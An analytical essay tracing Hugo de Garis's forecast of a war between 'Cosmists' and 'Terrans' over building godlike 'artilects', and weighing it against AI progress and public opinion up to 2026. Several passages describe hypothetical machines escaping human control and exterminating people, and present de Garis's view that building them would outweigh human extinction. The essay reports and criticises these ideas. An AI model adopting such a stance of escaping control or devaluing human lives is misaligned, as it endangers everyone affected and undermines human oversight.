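# Hugo de Garis's The Artilect War: the forecast of a war over godlike machines, assessed against events

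## The book, its author and how the scenario changed from 1989 to 2026

Hugo de Garis is an Australian-born computer scientist who spent most of two decades trying to build what he called artificial brains, in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. He retired in 2010. Outside his field, people know him mainly for the forecast in *The Artilect War: Cosmists vs. Terrans* (ETC Publications, 2005). He predicted that 21st-century technology would make it possible to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human, that humanity would split over whether to build them, and that the split would end in a war killing billions of people.

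The printed book grew out of a draft headed "Second Version, 2001", which circulated online and is still the only version free to read in full. De Garis had about four years to revise the draft before the book was printed, so it is good evidence of what he thought in 2001 but weaker evidence of the book's contents.

### The vocabulary

Most of de Garis's terms come from the glossary in his 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine far more intelligent than any human. He usually says trillions of trillions of times more intelligent, though he also speaks loosely of "early artilects" with quite modest abilities. His earlier paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), defined an artilect by its ability to modify itself beyond human control. He accepted that people would also build machines that showed real intelligence and stayed "totally obedient",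 but he refused to call those artilects. A very capable, obedient system could therefore be an artilect under the later definition but not the earlier one.

A Cosmist favours building artilects, even at the risk that they wipe out humanity. De Garis treats the choice as binary, so for him nobody can favour building them without accepting that risk. A Terran opposes building them because of it. The glossary entry for "Terran" also includes stopping the Cosmists "even if a major war is necessary", which puts part of the forecast into the definition. Plenty of people might think artilects too dangerous to build without being ready to kill anyone over it, and de Garis has to show that such people would become the Terrans of the glossary.

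Cyborgs, whom de Garis later also calls Cyborgists, want to become artilects by adding machine components to their own brains. He calls the question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species "species dominance", and expects it to be the main question in this century's politics, as who should own capital was in the last. The artilect war would be fought over this question between two groups of humans, the Terrans and the Cosmists. He distinguishes it from a "species dominance war" between humans and artilects, which he thinks humans would have no chance of winning. The Terrans would fight the Cosmists so that they never have to fight the machines. "Gigadeath" means deaths in the billions, which he considers typical of any major war late in the 21st century.

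### De Garis's career

De Garis was born in Sydney in 1947 and studied applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He escaped conscription for the Vietnam War with a letter from an antiwar psychiatrist, then left for England in his early twenties. He later settled in Brussels, grew bored with computer work in industry, and went back to university at 40 to study artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate in Brussels in 1991, according to a seminar biography from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University. Early in 1992 he moved to Japan, where he stayed eight years, most of them at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto. There he led a "Brain Builder Group" that evolved neural-network circuits in special hardware. In 2000 he joined Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt in 2001. He spent the next five years at Utah State University before taking posts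 in China, at Wuhan and then Xiamen.

In the autobiographical chapter of the draft, de Garis says that he campaigned in the European media in the 1980s as a "masculist", arguing that men should stop supporting wives who did not earn. He counts more than 150 media appearances in half a dozen countries. He writes that the campaign taught him he could push a new ideology to the media, and that he mentions it because it helps explain what he was now doing with Cosmism. This doesn't make his forecast false, but he already had that experience when he built the forecast to be repeated, with named camps, slogans and startling numbers.

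### The first version, 1989 and 1990

De Garis was still working on his doctorate when he published the scenario in *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for *AI Magazine* (De Garis, 1989). He expected that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain has neurons, and that within two, researchers would have learned to use that capacity in brainlike ways. At 25 years to a generation, that puts the hardware at about 2014 and the intelligence at about 2039. He called for a world conference on the matter.

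In the philosophical companion piece, written in May 1989 and printed in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* the following year, de Garis placed the decision whether to allow artilects "20 to 50 years from now", which is 2009 to 2039. He foresaw a bitter conflict between two camps, the Cosmists and the "Terras", on "a planetary and military scale". He did not estimate how many people it would kill, and mentioned billions of deaths only when he likened AI researchers of the late 1980s to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about a nuclear war that could kill that many.

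De Garis also thought the war might be avoided if spacecraft carried whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and live with the result. He added that some Terran politicians might find even this too risky, since the artilects could come back.

The 1990 paper already describes a take-off. Artilects would experiment on their own structure and keep what worked. Smarter machines would make better and faster redesigns, until people were to artilects what mice are to people. De Garis gave no estimate in the paper of how long this would take, but by 2001 he thought the war depended on how long it took.

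### The war moves to the end of the century

Within a few years de Garis had moved his dates later. In a 1996 paper on his brain-building project, he expected humanity to face the artilect only late in the 21st century. A text from his website, which Leitl (1997) reposted to a mailing list, is vaguer, placing humanity's development of a vastly superior species "in the coming centuries".

In 1990, emigration into space had looked like a possible escape from the conflict, but by 1997 it had become the start of the war. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised an interview de Garis had given to *Wired* that August, in which the Cosmists would flee into space to build their artilects and the Terrans would pursue them with intent to destroy. The scenario included billions of deaths by September 1999 at the latest, when a mailing-list post, *Artilects & stuff*, quoted him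 as calling such a war "almost inevitable before the end of the 21st century".

In 1990 de Garis had put his hopes in connectionism, the programme of modelling the brain with networks of artificial neurons. He expected engineers to build brainlike machines, physiologists to experiment on them, and the two together to make rapid progress. By 2001 he had pushed his forecast back because he thought nanotechnology had to come first. Neuroscience was "still painfully inadequate", he wrote in the draft, and would stay so until nanotechnology supplied molecule-sized tools for exploring the brain, which he expected in about 2020 to 2030. Brain builders would have to wait until then to copy what the neuroscientists found, one piece at a time. A profile from his Starlab period on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, *Hugo de Garis*, quotes him as saying "Real AI is still many decades away."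 His ten years of trying to build a brain probably contributed to his later forecast.

The slower schedule postponed the war, but the war in the draft also depends on it. De Garis defines "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the moment when that intelligence shoots up exponentially. If the climb takes less than about five years, he writes, the public will not have time to divide and arm, so there will be no artilect war, though there might still be a war between humans and artilects. He thought the climb would not start before 2030 and would take at least ten years, probably a lot longer.

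On those figures, machines would reach human-level intelligence in 2040 at the earliest. He did not expect a take-off "in the next 50 years or so", meaning before about 2050. But he also thought a ten-year climb would be long enough for the debate to escalate into war, so a war in the 2040s was possible on his own assumptions, though he thought the late-century date more likely. He admitted that his assumption of a slow climb might be wrong. If researchers needed only a few pieces of the puzzle, artilects could escape human control "in seconds" and the debate would become irrelevant.

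The forecast is more conditional than the book's title suggests. It holds only if, for a decade or more, machines are good enough to frighten people but still weak enough for people to stop.

### The printed book and after

The 2005 edition kept the two camps in its subtitle and the death toll in the billions. De Garis gave the most compact statement of the scenario in a paper also titled *The Artilect War*, which he presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis in March 2008. In the paper, the war still comes in the second half of the century, or late in it, and still kills billions, but the events leading to it are different. A Terran coup against a world government, which he thought likely to exist by mid-century, replaces the draft's secret asteroid colony.

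The Cyborgs also became more prominent in the scenario. Readers of the early essays had urged de Garis to treat them as a separate camp, but in the draft he declined. He wanted to keep the scenario simple, and he thought the Terrans would hate an advanced Cyborg as much as any artilect. He also thought a human brain inside an artilect the size of an asteroid would be too small a part to matter. He granted that the distinction would be useful early on, while the human and machine parts of a Cyborg were still comparable. In the 2008 paper he writes of "two (arguably three)" groups and gives the Cyborgs their own section of arguments. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), which introduced him to listeners of a podcast on the future of technology, lists both Cyborgists and Cosmists as the Terrans' opponents, though the war has only two sides in all these versions.

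His confidence in the forecast varied, sometimes within the same text. In the introduction to the 2001 draft he called a major war "almost certain", but in the chapter on the war he presented the details as one sample scenario among many. In the abstract of the 2008 paper he stated without qualification that the war would kill billions, but a few pages later he wrote that the issue "may lead" to a war. In an academic book chapter, De Garis and Halioris (2009) claimed only that the debate could cause global conflict.

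| Version | When the machines come | When the war comes | Deaths | Camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, de Garis in *AI Magazine* | Brain-scale hardware within one generation, brainlike use within two | No date in the abstract | No figure in the abstract | None named in the abstract |
| 1990, de Garis in *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* (written 1989) | One to two generations; decision in 20 to 50 years (2009–2039) | No separate date | No figure | Cosmists, Terras |
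| 1996–1997, brain-building paper and Leitl's repost | Late 21st century (1996); "the coming centuries" (1997) | No date | No figure | Only the Cosmists named (1997) |
| 1999, *Artilects & stuff* | 21st century | Before the end of the 21st century | Billions | Cosmists, Terrans |
| 2001 draft, de Garis | First signs of intelligence not before 2030; human level at least 10 years later; no take-off for about 50 years | Second half of the century, probably late | Billions | Cosmists (including Cyborgs), Terrans |
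| 2005 printed book | By the end of the 21st century | 21st century | Billions | Cosmists, Terrans; Cyborgs as a third group |
| 2008, de Garis at the Memphis conference | 21st century; one bit per atom by about 2020 | Second half of the century, or late in it | Billions | Cosmists, Terrans, Cyborgs |
| 2012, Danaylov | No date | Second half of the century | Possibly billions | Cosmists, Terrans, Cyborgists |

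From 1999 onwards, de Garis hardly changed his date for the war, but he kept pushing back the date for public debate. In the draft he expected intellectuals to be arguing vigorously well within the years 2000 to 2010. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay for Ray Kurzweil's website in February 2001, de Garis (2001) bet that the debate would be "on everyone's mind" within a few years. By 2012, when he was advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance, he expected the issue to be mainstream by 2014.

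ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave de Garis an obvious occasion to revise his timetable. In June 2026 he talked for 90 minutes with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligent AI. The summary published with the interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, lists AI timelines among the topics and reports that current systems impress de Garis. It still describes the artilect war as Cosmists against Terrans, and gives no new date for the machines or the war.

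### "Publicly" a Terran, "privately" a Cosmist

De Garis sides with the Cosmists in the conflict he predicts. By his own account, he presented both cases evenly for about ten years, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to choose while staying neutral himself. The 1997 website text describes him as a Cosmist "deep down". In the February 2001 essay he answers "I'm both", but then argues as a Cosmist that the extinction of humanity would be a smaller tragedy than never building the first artilect, which would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people.

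De Garis asks readers of the draft to imagine that an alien visited the earth three billion years ago and altered the DNA of every bacterium so that none could ever evolve into many-celled life. There would be no plants, animals, Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. He argues that if that would be a tragedy, so would stopping evolution at the human level, even though the rise of many-celled life was "no picnic for the bacteria".

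De Garis is partly Terran because he wants the public to have a say. In the draft he writes, "So publicly I'm Terran," but also, "Privately I'm Cosmist." He reasons that a complete Cosmist would carry on the work quietly and not raise the alarm. He wants to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain and dreads being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". He adds that the Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and that he has lived for years with the effects of genocide.

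De Garis said he kept building brains because it was too early to stop. He expected near-human intelligence to take decades, and until then brainlike machines would clean houses, teach children and take over dull or dangerous jobs. He put this useful period at about 30 years in the essay and at 30 to 40 in the draft, so on his own schedule the moment to decide falls between 2031 and 2041. He thought humanity should spend the years until then debating the decision.

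This answer conflicts with another entry in his own glossary, "Creeping Cosmism". The term refers to the economic, political and military momentum that he expects to make artilect research extremely hard even to slow down by mid-century. That momentum would accumulate over thirty more years of profitable brain building. He also did not always want the research to be easy to slow down. In the text that Leitl reposted, de Garis told readers in the US defence establishment that his group was working closely with Chinese researchers, invited those readers to collaborate too, and remarked that playing on such rivalries "only accelerates the rise of Cosmism". He said he was quite upfront about it. This is hard to reconcile with his public role of giving humanity the chance to refuse.

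The profile on Goertzel's website compares de Garis with Bill Joy and Jaron Lanier, technologists who were also issuing warnings at the time. Their work was only indirectly connected to the technologies they feared, whereas de Garis was "working directly on building brains" while telling people that brain building might destroy the world. But when a correspondent worried that the horror stories might lead to a ban, de Garis replied that he would take the advice to heart, since he yielded to pressure enough for his work to continue.

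De Garis no longer has a laboratory to protect. According to the Lifeboat Foundation summary, in 2026 he was still torn between admiring posthuman intelligence and fearing it. He treated current AI systems almost as intellectual companions, and doubted that humanity could guarantee long-term control over self-improving machines.

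## How the machines were to become godlike

The "trillions of trillions" in de Garis's forecast come from a calculation in the 2008 paper. It compares how many bits a human brain can process each second with how many a machine could flip each second if every atom in it stored one bit. A brain has about 100 billion neurons (10¹¹), each connected to roughly ten thousand others (10⁴). Each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶ bits a second for the whole brain.

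De Garis bases his estimate on an object that fits in the hand, such as an apple, which contains about 10²⁴ atoms. He expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, with the atom's normal state standing for 0 and an excited state for 1. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object can flip 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits a second. He used that figure in the 2001 draft and rounded it up to 10⁴⁰ in 2008.

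| | Calculation | Bits per second | Multiple of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections × 10 bits | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Hand-held machine | 10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ flips | 10³⁹, rounded up to 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid-sized machine | Not shown | 10⁵² | 10³⁶ |

The asteroid figure doesn't quite fit the rest. At a femtosecond per flip, 10⁵² flips a second would take 10³⁷ atoms, or a rock about 600 metres across. In the draft he gives an asteroid 10⁴⁰ atoms, which would make it about six kilometres across and a thousand times faster. But the margins are so large that being off by a factor of a thousand in either direction doesn't affect his argument.

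De Garis also makes a more modest comparison in the draft, based on memory capacity. He allows a trillion bits to simulate each neuron, which he thinks may be overkill, and calculates that an asteroid could hold 10¹⁸ human brains. Each would think roughly a million times faster than a person, because electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light and nerve signals at a few hundred metres a second at most. He reckons such a machine would finish a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds.

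### The heat problem

In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat. Erasure sets a bit that could have been 0 or 1 to a definite 0, which makes the memory more ordered. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder cannot fall, so the memory must release heat that raises the disorder of its surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

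Erasing one bit releases very little heat, but a machine that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. The sunlight reaching the whole Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, so de Garis's apple-sized machine would give off more than 100 times as much. He knew this, and wrote that such circuits would explode.

De Garis's solution to the heat problem was reversible computing, which erases almost no information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs produced it, so information is lost. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs, and anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs. A computer made of such gates can run a calculation forwards, copy the answer, then run backwards to its starting state. This takes twice as long, but in theory it produces hardly any heat. De Garis called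 reversible computing one of the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century, because without heat he saw no limit to the size of a computer.

The principle is sound, but real reversible circuits waste less energy the more slowly they run, and de Garis wants them to switch in a femtosecond. Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum energy for changing state that fast, about one electronvolt per atom. To keep its heat down to one kilowatt, a machine making 10³⁹ flips a second would have to lose less than one part in 10¹⁷ of that energy per flip. Engineers are nowhere near this. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing was still working on prototype chips that recover part of the energy in their circuits, and everyday computers erase bits constantly.

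However, he needs reversible computing only for his most extravagant numbers. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, roughly 700,000 times his figure for the brain. Today's chips use well over a thousand times the minimum energy, so reaching the limit is also a long way off, but it requires no new kind of computing. People could quarrel over machines that were merely much smarter than they are, and the physics of heat easily allows such machines.

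### One bit per atom

Laboratories met the 2020 deadline in a narrow sense. In 2017 researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single holmium atom and read it back, but they did this with only a couple of atoms, and they needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and temperatures near absolute zero.

De Garis forecast a working object with 10²⁴ such bits, or about 125 billion terabytes. In 2025 the Japanese manufacturer Kioxia announced a 245-terabyte solid-state drive, which was about the most storage anyone could hold in one hand. His figure is about 500 million times larger, a gap of 29 doublings. At the rate he assumed, one doubling every year or two, manufacturers would need another 29 to 58 years to close it. His date was wrong by decades, but if the industry could keep up that pace, the Avogadro machine (his name for the device) would still arrive this century.

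### From speed to intelligence

De Garis accepted that speed is not intelligence. In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second and were "far from being intelligent by human standards". Some colleagues had accused him of ignoring the difference. He replied in the draft that it can be done, because nature assembles an intelligent, conscious being out of molecules every time a baby develops. He added that engineers could copy nature's method as closely as necessary.

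The copying would start with the molecule-sized robots he expected from nanotechnology, and with scanners good enough to record each neuron and connection. He reported that some people expected scanners to be able, by about 2020, to detect individual synapses and show whether each one excited or inhibited its neuron. Researchers would load the scan into a very large computer and experiment on it. Their experiments would lead to an "intelligence theory", which would explain why Einstein was cleverer than most people and what to increase in a machine to make it cleverer still. In an interview with Bruno Bayley for *Vice*, he described the method as working out how the brain works, putting that in a machine and speeding it up a million times.

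Very little of this has happened. There is no theory of intelligence, and nobody has built the robots. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, about 140,000 neurons, but it used electron-microscope images of a dead brain cut into thin slices.

### Evolved circuits and de Garis's own brains

Even with a theory, nobody could wire up a quadrillion connections by hand. De Garis proposed "evolutionary engineering", the method he used in his own research. For his doctorate he described a network of 16 neurons as a string of 2,048 bits, which set the strength of its 256 connections. A computer generated random strings, built the network each one described, and used it to move a pair of stick legs. It copied the strings that moved the legs furthest, with small random changes and some swapping of parts, and discarded the rest. It repeated this for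 hundreds of rounds until the legs walked.

The engineer doesn't need to understand the resulting circuit, so it can be more complex than anything a person could design. But the engineer must be able to score it. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on Goertzel's website, identifies this as the main limitation of de Garis's hardware, because the user had to specify exactly which outputs the network should give for each input, and a skill like dealing with other minds can't be specified that way. De Garis called the method a "black art" and admitted that some circuits would not evolve.

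In 1993 de Garis announced that he would build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001, when most researchers were working with tens or hundreds. By 2001 the hardware of his CAM-Brain Machine had capacity for 75 million, which he described as "only one order of magnitude off". It had room for up to 64,000 circuits of about a thousand neurons each, but his team was still evolving them one at a time, for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down. He admitted that he had no artificial brain to show anyone.

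The next goal was Robokoneko, a robot kitten with a billion artificial neurons. Starlab paid de Garis's salary but underfunded the project, and then went bankrupt. He published his last paper on the machine in 2002 and never finished the kitten. In 2008 he started the China-Brain Project, which had 3 million yuan over four years to build a brain of 15,000 evolved circuits, less than a quarter of the number he had planned in 2001. He retired in late 2010, more than a year before the grant was due to end.

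These failures damage his method more than his forecast. "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed," he wrote in the draft.

### The quantum step

De Garis also expected artilects to be quantum computers. A quantum register of N bits can be in a blend of all its 2ᴺ possible states at once, and he took this to mean that it performs 2ᴺ calculations in the time an ordinary computer performs one. For an asteroid with 10⁴⁰ bits, the advantage would be 2 to the power of 10⁴⁰. He concluded that his figure of trillions of trillions of trillions was far too low.

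This is a common misunderstanding. Measuring the register gives only one of the states, so a quantum computer is useful only when an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, such as factoring large numbers. For a plain search through 2ᴺ possibilities, a quantum computer needs at least about 2 to the power of N/2 steps, which is still far too many when N is large. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson warns under the title of his blog that quantum computers "won't solve hard problems instantly by just trying all solutions in parallel".

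AI has recently helped to establish the limits of quantum computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlights a result from an OpenAI release about yes-or-no questions that have an answer for every possible string of bits. The result settles how many fewer bits a quantum computer can look up to answer such questions. An ordinary computer needs at most about the fourth power of the number a quantum computer needs. A month later, an AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random bits. Quantum computers may still be valuable for particular jobs, but they don't provide the general multiplication of intelligence that de Garis wanted.

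### Networks trained on data

AI reached its present abilities by a route de Garis did not plan for. A language model begins as a network with random connection strengths. It guesses the next piece of a text, and the training program calculates how a small change to each connection would have improved the guess. The program makes all these changes at once and repeats the process over an enormous body of text. As with de Garis's evolved circuits, nobody designs or fully understands the result, but his method relied on random mutations that happened to help, whereas the training program calculates each correction.

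The artificial neuron is loosely based on biology, but the method takes very little else from neuroscience. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: initial training on data, reinforcement training (rewarding good results), more computing time for each question, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Engineers can improve all four without knowing how the brain stores memories.

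Mathematics shows how far this has gone. Fortune (2026) recounts that in mid-2025 AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate well. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it used a "completely new bizarre code". Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that by 20 November Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous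 problem about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

Machines can now solve research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for generations, and they do it without one-bit-per-atom memory, reversible circuits, quantum computing or a theory of the brain. De Garis was right that growing computer power would make intelligent machines possible and that their builders would not fully understand them, but he was wrong about nearly all the advances he thought would be needed first.

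### Many decades, or a few years

His timetable depended on those missing steps. De Garis wrote in the draft that it would take "at least 50 years" even to begin making real achievements in artificial brains. He reasoned that copying the human brain would be slow because it is a hodge-podge, built by evolution adding new parts to older ones. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to machines that copy the brain.

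De Garis was less cautious about household machines, which he expected to hold conversations and do chores within 20 years. ChatGPT could hold conversations only a year or so after that deadline, but machines' ability to do chores has lagged well behind.

Some current forecasts seem to support his longer timetable. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both dates fall after 2040, the earliest that de Garis expected human-level machines.

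But the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results. Its members also belong to groups with a poor recent record of forecasting AI progress. Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest errors, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. The medians of 2047 and 2050 are therefore more likely to be too late than too early.

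In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast with a much shorter timeline. They had moved their forecasts to earlier dates after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now think it likely that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors.

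No take-off has happened yet, so de Garis could still be right that none will come before about 2050. But he expected the delay because he thought neuroscience would progress slowly, and AI is already speeding up AI research without relying on that progress.

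## How the public was to divide, and what has happened so far

De Garis expected people to take sides while machines were still approaching human intelligence. He gave each side a chapter of arguments in the 2001 draft. He admitted he had chosen labels that favour the Cosmists, since "Cosmist" suggests someone looking out at the universe and "Terran" someone looking inwards.

### The case for building artilects

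De Garis is most moved by the "Big Picture" argument. A person lives for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, on a planet circling one of 200 billion stars in one galaxy among billions. He argues that human extinction would hardly matter on that scale, whereas an immortal artilect could travel through the universe and learn things no human brain could grasp. He admits that most people don't care about this, and guesses that Cosmism will appeal mainly to more intelligent people.

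De Garis needs to show that a more intelligent being is worth more, but he mostly just asserts it. If the universe is indifferent to people because they are small and short-lived, it is just as indifferent to an artilect the size of an asteroid.

His second argument is religious. He regards the established religions as superstition but shares the longing behind them, and he sees the artilect as a god that a scientist could believe in and even help to build. "An artilect would be a magnificent pyramid," he writes, thinking of the pharaohs' wish to leave a mark. He expects Cosmism to inspire the fanaticism of a new religion, and notes that major religions have caused major wars. He also thinks that once the whole world is rich, people will be bored and want a new goal.

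The economic and military arguments are about why artilects would be hard to stop, rather than why anyone would want them. Making machines that talk, clean and teach would become the world's largest industry, and millions of people would depend on it for their living. The United States and China would be rivals for decades, and neither country's defence ministry could let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. Public pressure might slow commercial research, but governments would protect the weapons laboratories and make their work more secret.

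Events have supported the economic argument best. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) put the combined spending plans of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $650 billion and called AI an engine of US economic growth.

### The case against

De Garis's Terrans fear that artilects will come to see people as pests and kill them as casually as people swat mosquitoes. They argue that nobody can know the risk is small, as a Cosmist might claim, because engineers will evolve artilects instead of designing them and so can't predict what a machine will do from how it is built. Testing doesn't solve the problem, in their view, since a machine as clever as a person could do harm during the test. They conclude that the only way to be sure of zero risk is never to build an artilect.

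Engineers ended up training networks instead of evolving them, but they can't reliably predict a trained network's behaviour from its connections either, so the argument still holds. It proves less than the Terrans want, because people accept many risks that nobody can quantify exactly, and a rule of zero risk would forbid almost every powerful technology. The Terrans need to estimate this risk to show that it is too high for what is at stake.

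The Terrans' complaint about fairness doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Cosmists would be risking everyone's lives, including those of people who had refused to take the risk, and de Garis gives them no good answer to this objection.

### Cyborgs and the grain of sugar

Cyborgs want to experience godlike intelligence themselves. Some also think this would keep the peace, since if everyone upgraded, no ordinary humans would be left to feel threatened. De Garis calls the idea naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate, and he expects millions or even billions of people to refuse.

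He asks readers to imagine a young mother who adds a "grain of sugar" of computing matter to her newborn's brain. On his figures, a cubic millimetre of this matter could process about 10³⁶ bits a second, against 10¹⁶ for the human brain. The child would look human but spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts. He says the mother has in effect "killed" her baby. Terrans would be revolted, and they would also become more paranoid because they couldn't easily tell a Cyborg from a human at a distance. In the 2008 paper, de Garis adds that seeing Cyborgs in daily life would make the Terrans attack sooner.

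The story depends on one-bit-per-atom hardware that nobody has. It also assumes that spare computing capacity will produce alien thoughts. A phone does arithmetic billions of times faster than its owner without making the owner any less human. The mother's choice would be horrifying if the grain had a mind of its own, but its speed alone doesn't tell us whether it would. That also depends on what the grain does. De Garis's point about unequal rates of enhancement is stronger because it doesn't depend on the enormous numbers. Even modest implants could set the people who have them against the people who refuse them.

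### The audience votes

At the end of his lectures, de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, given the risk that they might choose to wipe it out. He expected about 10% to say yes, but the first vote split roughly in half. Later votes stayed between 40/60 and 60/40, even after he made the Terran arguments and the horrors of gigadeath more vivid. At first he suspected that people new to the subject were voting at random, but he later decided that most of them were torn, as he was. Some who weren't torn told him he deserved to be killed if he carried on, and he would reply that they were among the first Terrans.

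The votes de Garis took at his lectures are poor evidence of public opinion. People who go to a lecture about godlike machines have chosen to be there, and it is easy to vote yes when the machines are decades away. He doesn't report how many people voted. He also allowed only two answers, so anyone who thought "only if it's safe" had to choose yes or no.

He concluded that such an even split would make the war more bitter. But if he was right that his listeners were torn, they could see both sides and would be hard to recruit into an army. He also did not expect the split to stay even. He writes in the draft that most people will side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is such a powerful emotion.

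Polls suggest that his first guess of 10% was closer than his audiences' votes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults. Only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and 64% wanted it either never built or not built until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns against uncontrolled AI development and didn't ask de Garis's question, but the gap is very large.

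Most people also seem to prefer regulation, which his vote didn't offer as an option. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026, found that respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. De Garis would say that this middle position can't last, because humanity must eventually either build artilects or not. He would be right if nobody could ever show that such machines were safe, but as long as people think somebody might, they have no reason to join either camp.

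### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs today

A few prominent people hold something like the Cosmist view. Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. Elon Musk says that Google's co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. But unlike de Garis's Cosmists, who admit the danger and build the machines anyway, people with these views tend to play the danger down.

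The heads of the AI companies come closer on that point. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they went on building AI. Under de Garis's binary rule they are Cosmists, but they say they are building it to benefit people, and none of them argues that artilects would be worth human extinction. De Garis predicted that industry leaders would avoid describing artilects so vividly that they frightened the public. He may be right, but this prediction makes his theory hard to test, because he can count their silence as evidence for it.

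Among opponents, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to the glossary's definition of a Terran. In *Time* in March 2023, he called for an international halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wants states to enforce an agreement and rejects violence by individuals.

Real Cyborgs barely exist. Musk founded the company Neuralink partly so that people could keep up with AI, which is close to the Cyborg argument, but by early 2026 only about 20 people had its implant. Most of them are paralysed and use it to control a computer by thought. The best users manage roughly 10 bits a second, the rate de Garis assumed for a single connection in the brain. The implant carries signals out of the brain and doesn't make anyone more intelligent.

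### From the first warnings to public unease

De Garis predicted that researchers would give the first warnings and that most people would ignore them as science fiction. According to Danaylov, de Garis expected this to change by 2014 because the film he was advising on and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse* were both due in 2013. Spielberg shelved *Robopocalypse* in January 2013. The following year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and warnings from Stephen Hawking and Musk made headlines, so de Garis was right that the subject would reach a wider audience. But governments took it up seriously only in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, about nine years later than he expected.

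De Garis thought that people would watch their household robots improve every year until they began to ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Chatbots prompted that question instead. He also expected national laboratories to be a decade or more ahead of public awareness. But companies build the leading systems and usually release them within months, so the public has had much less time to get used to each advance. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% said the pace was too fast and 2% said too slow.

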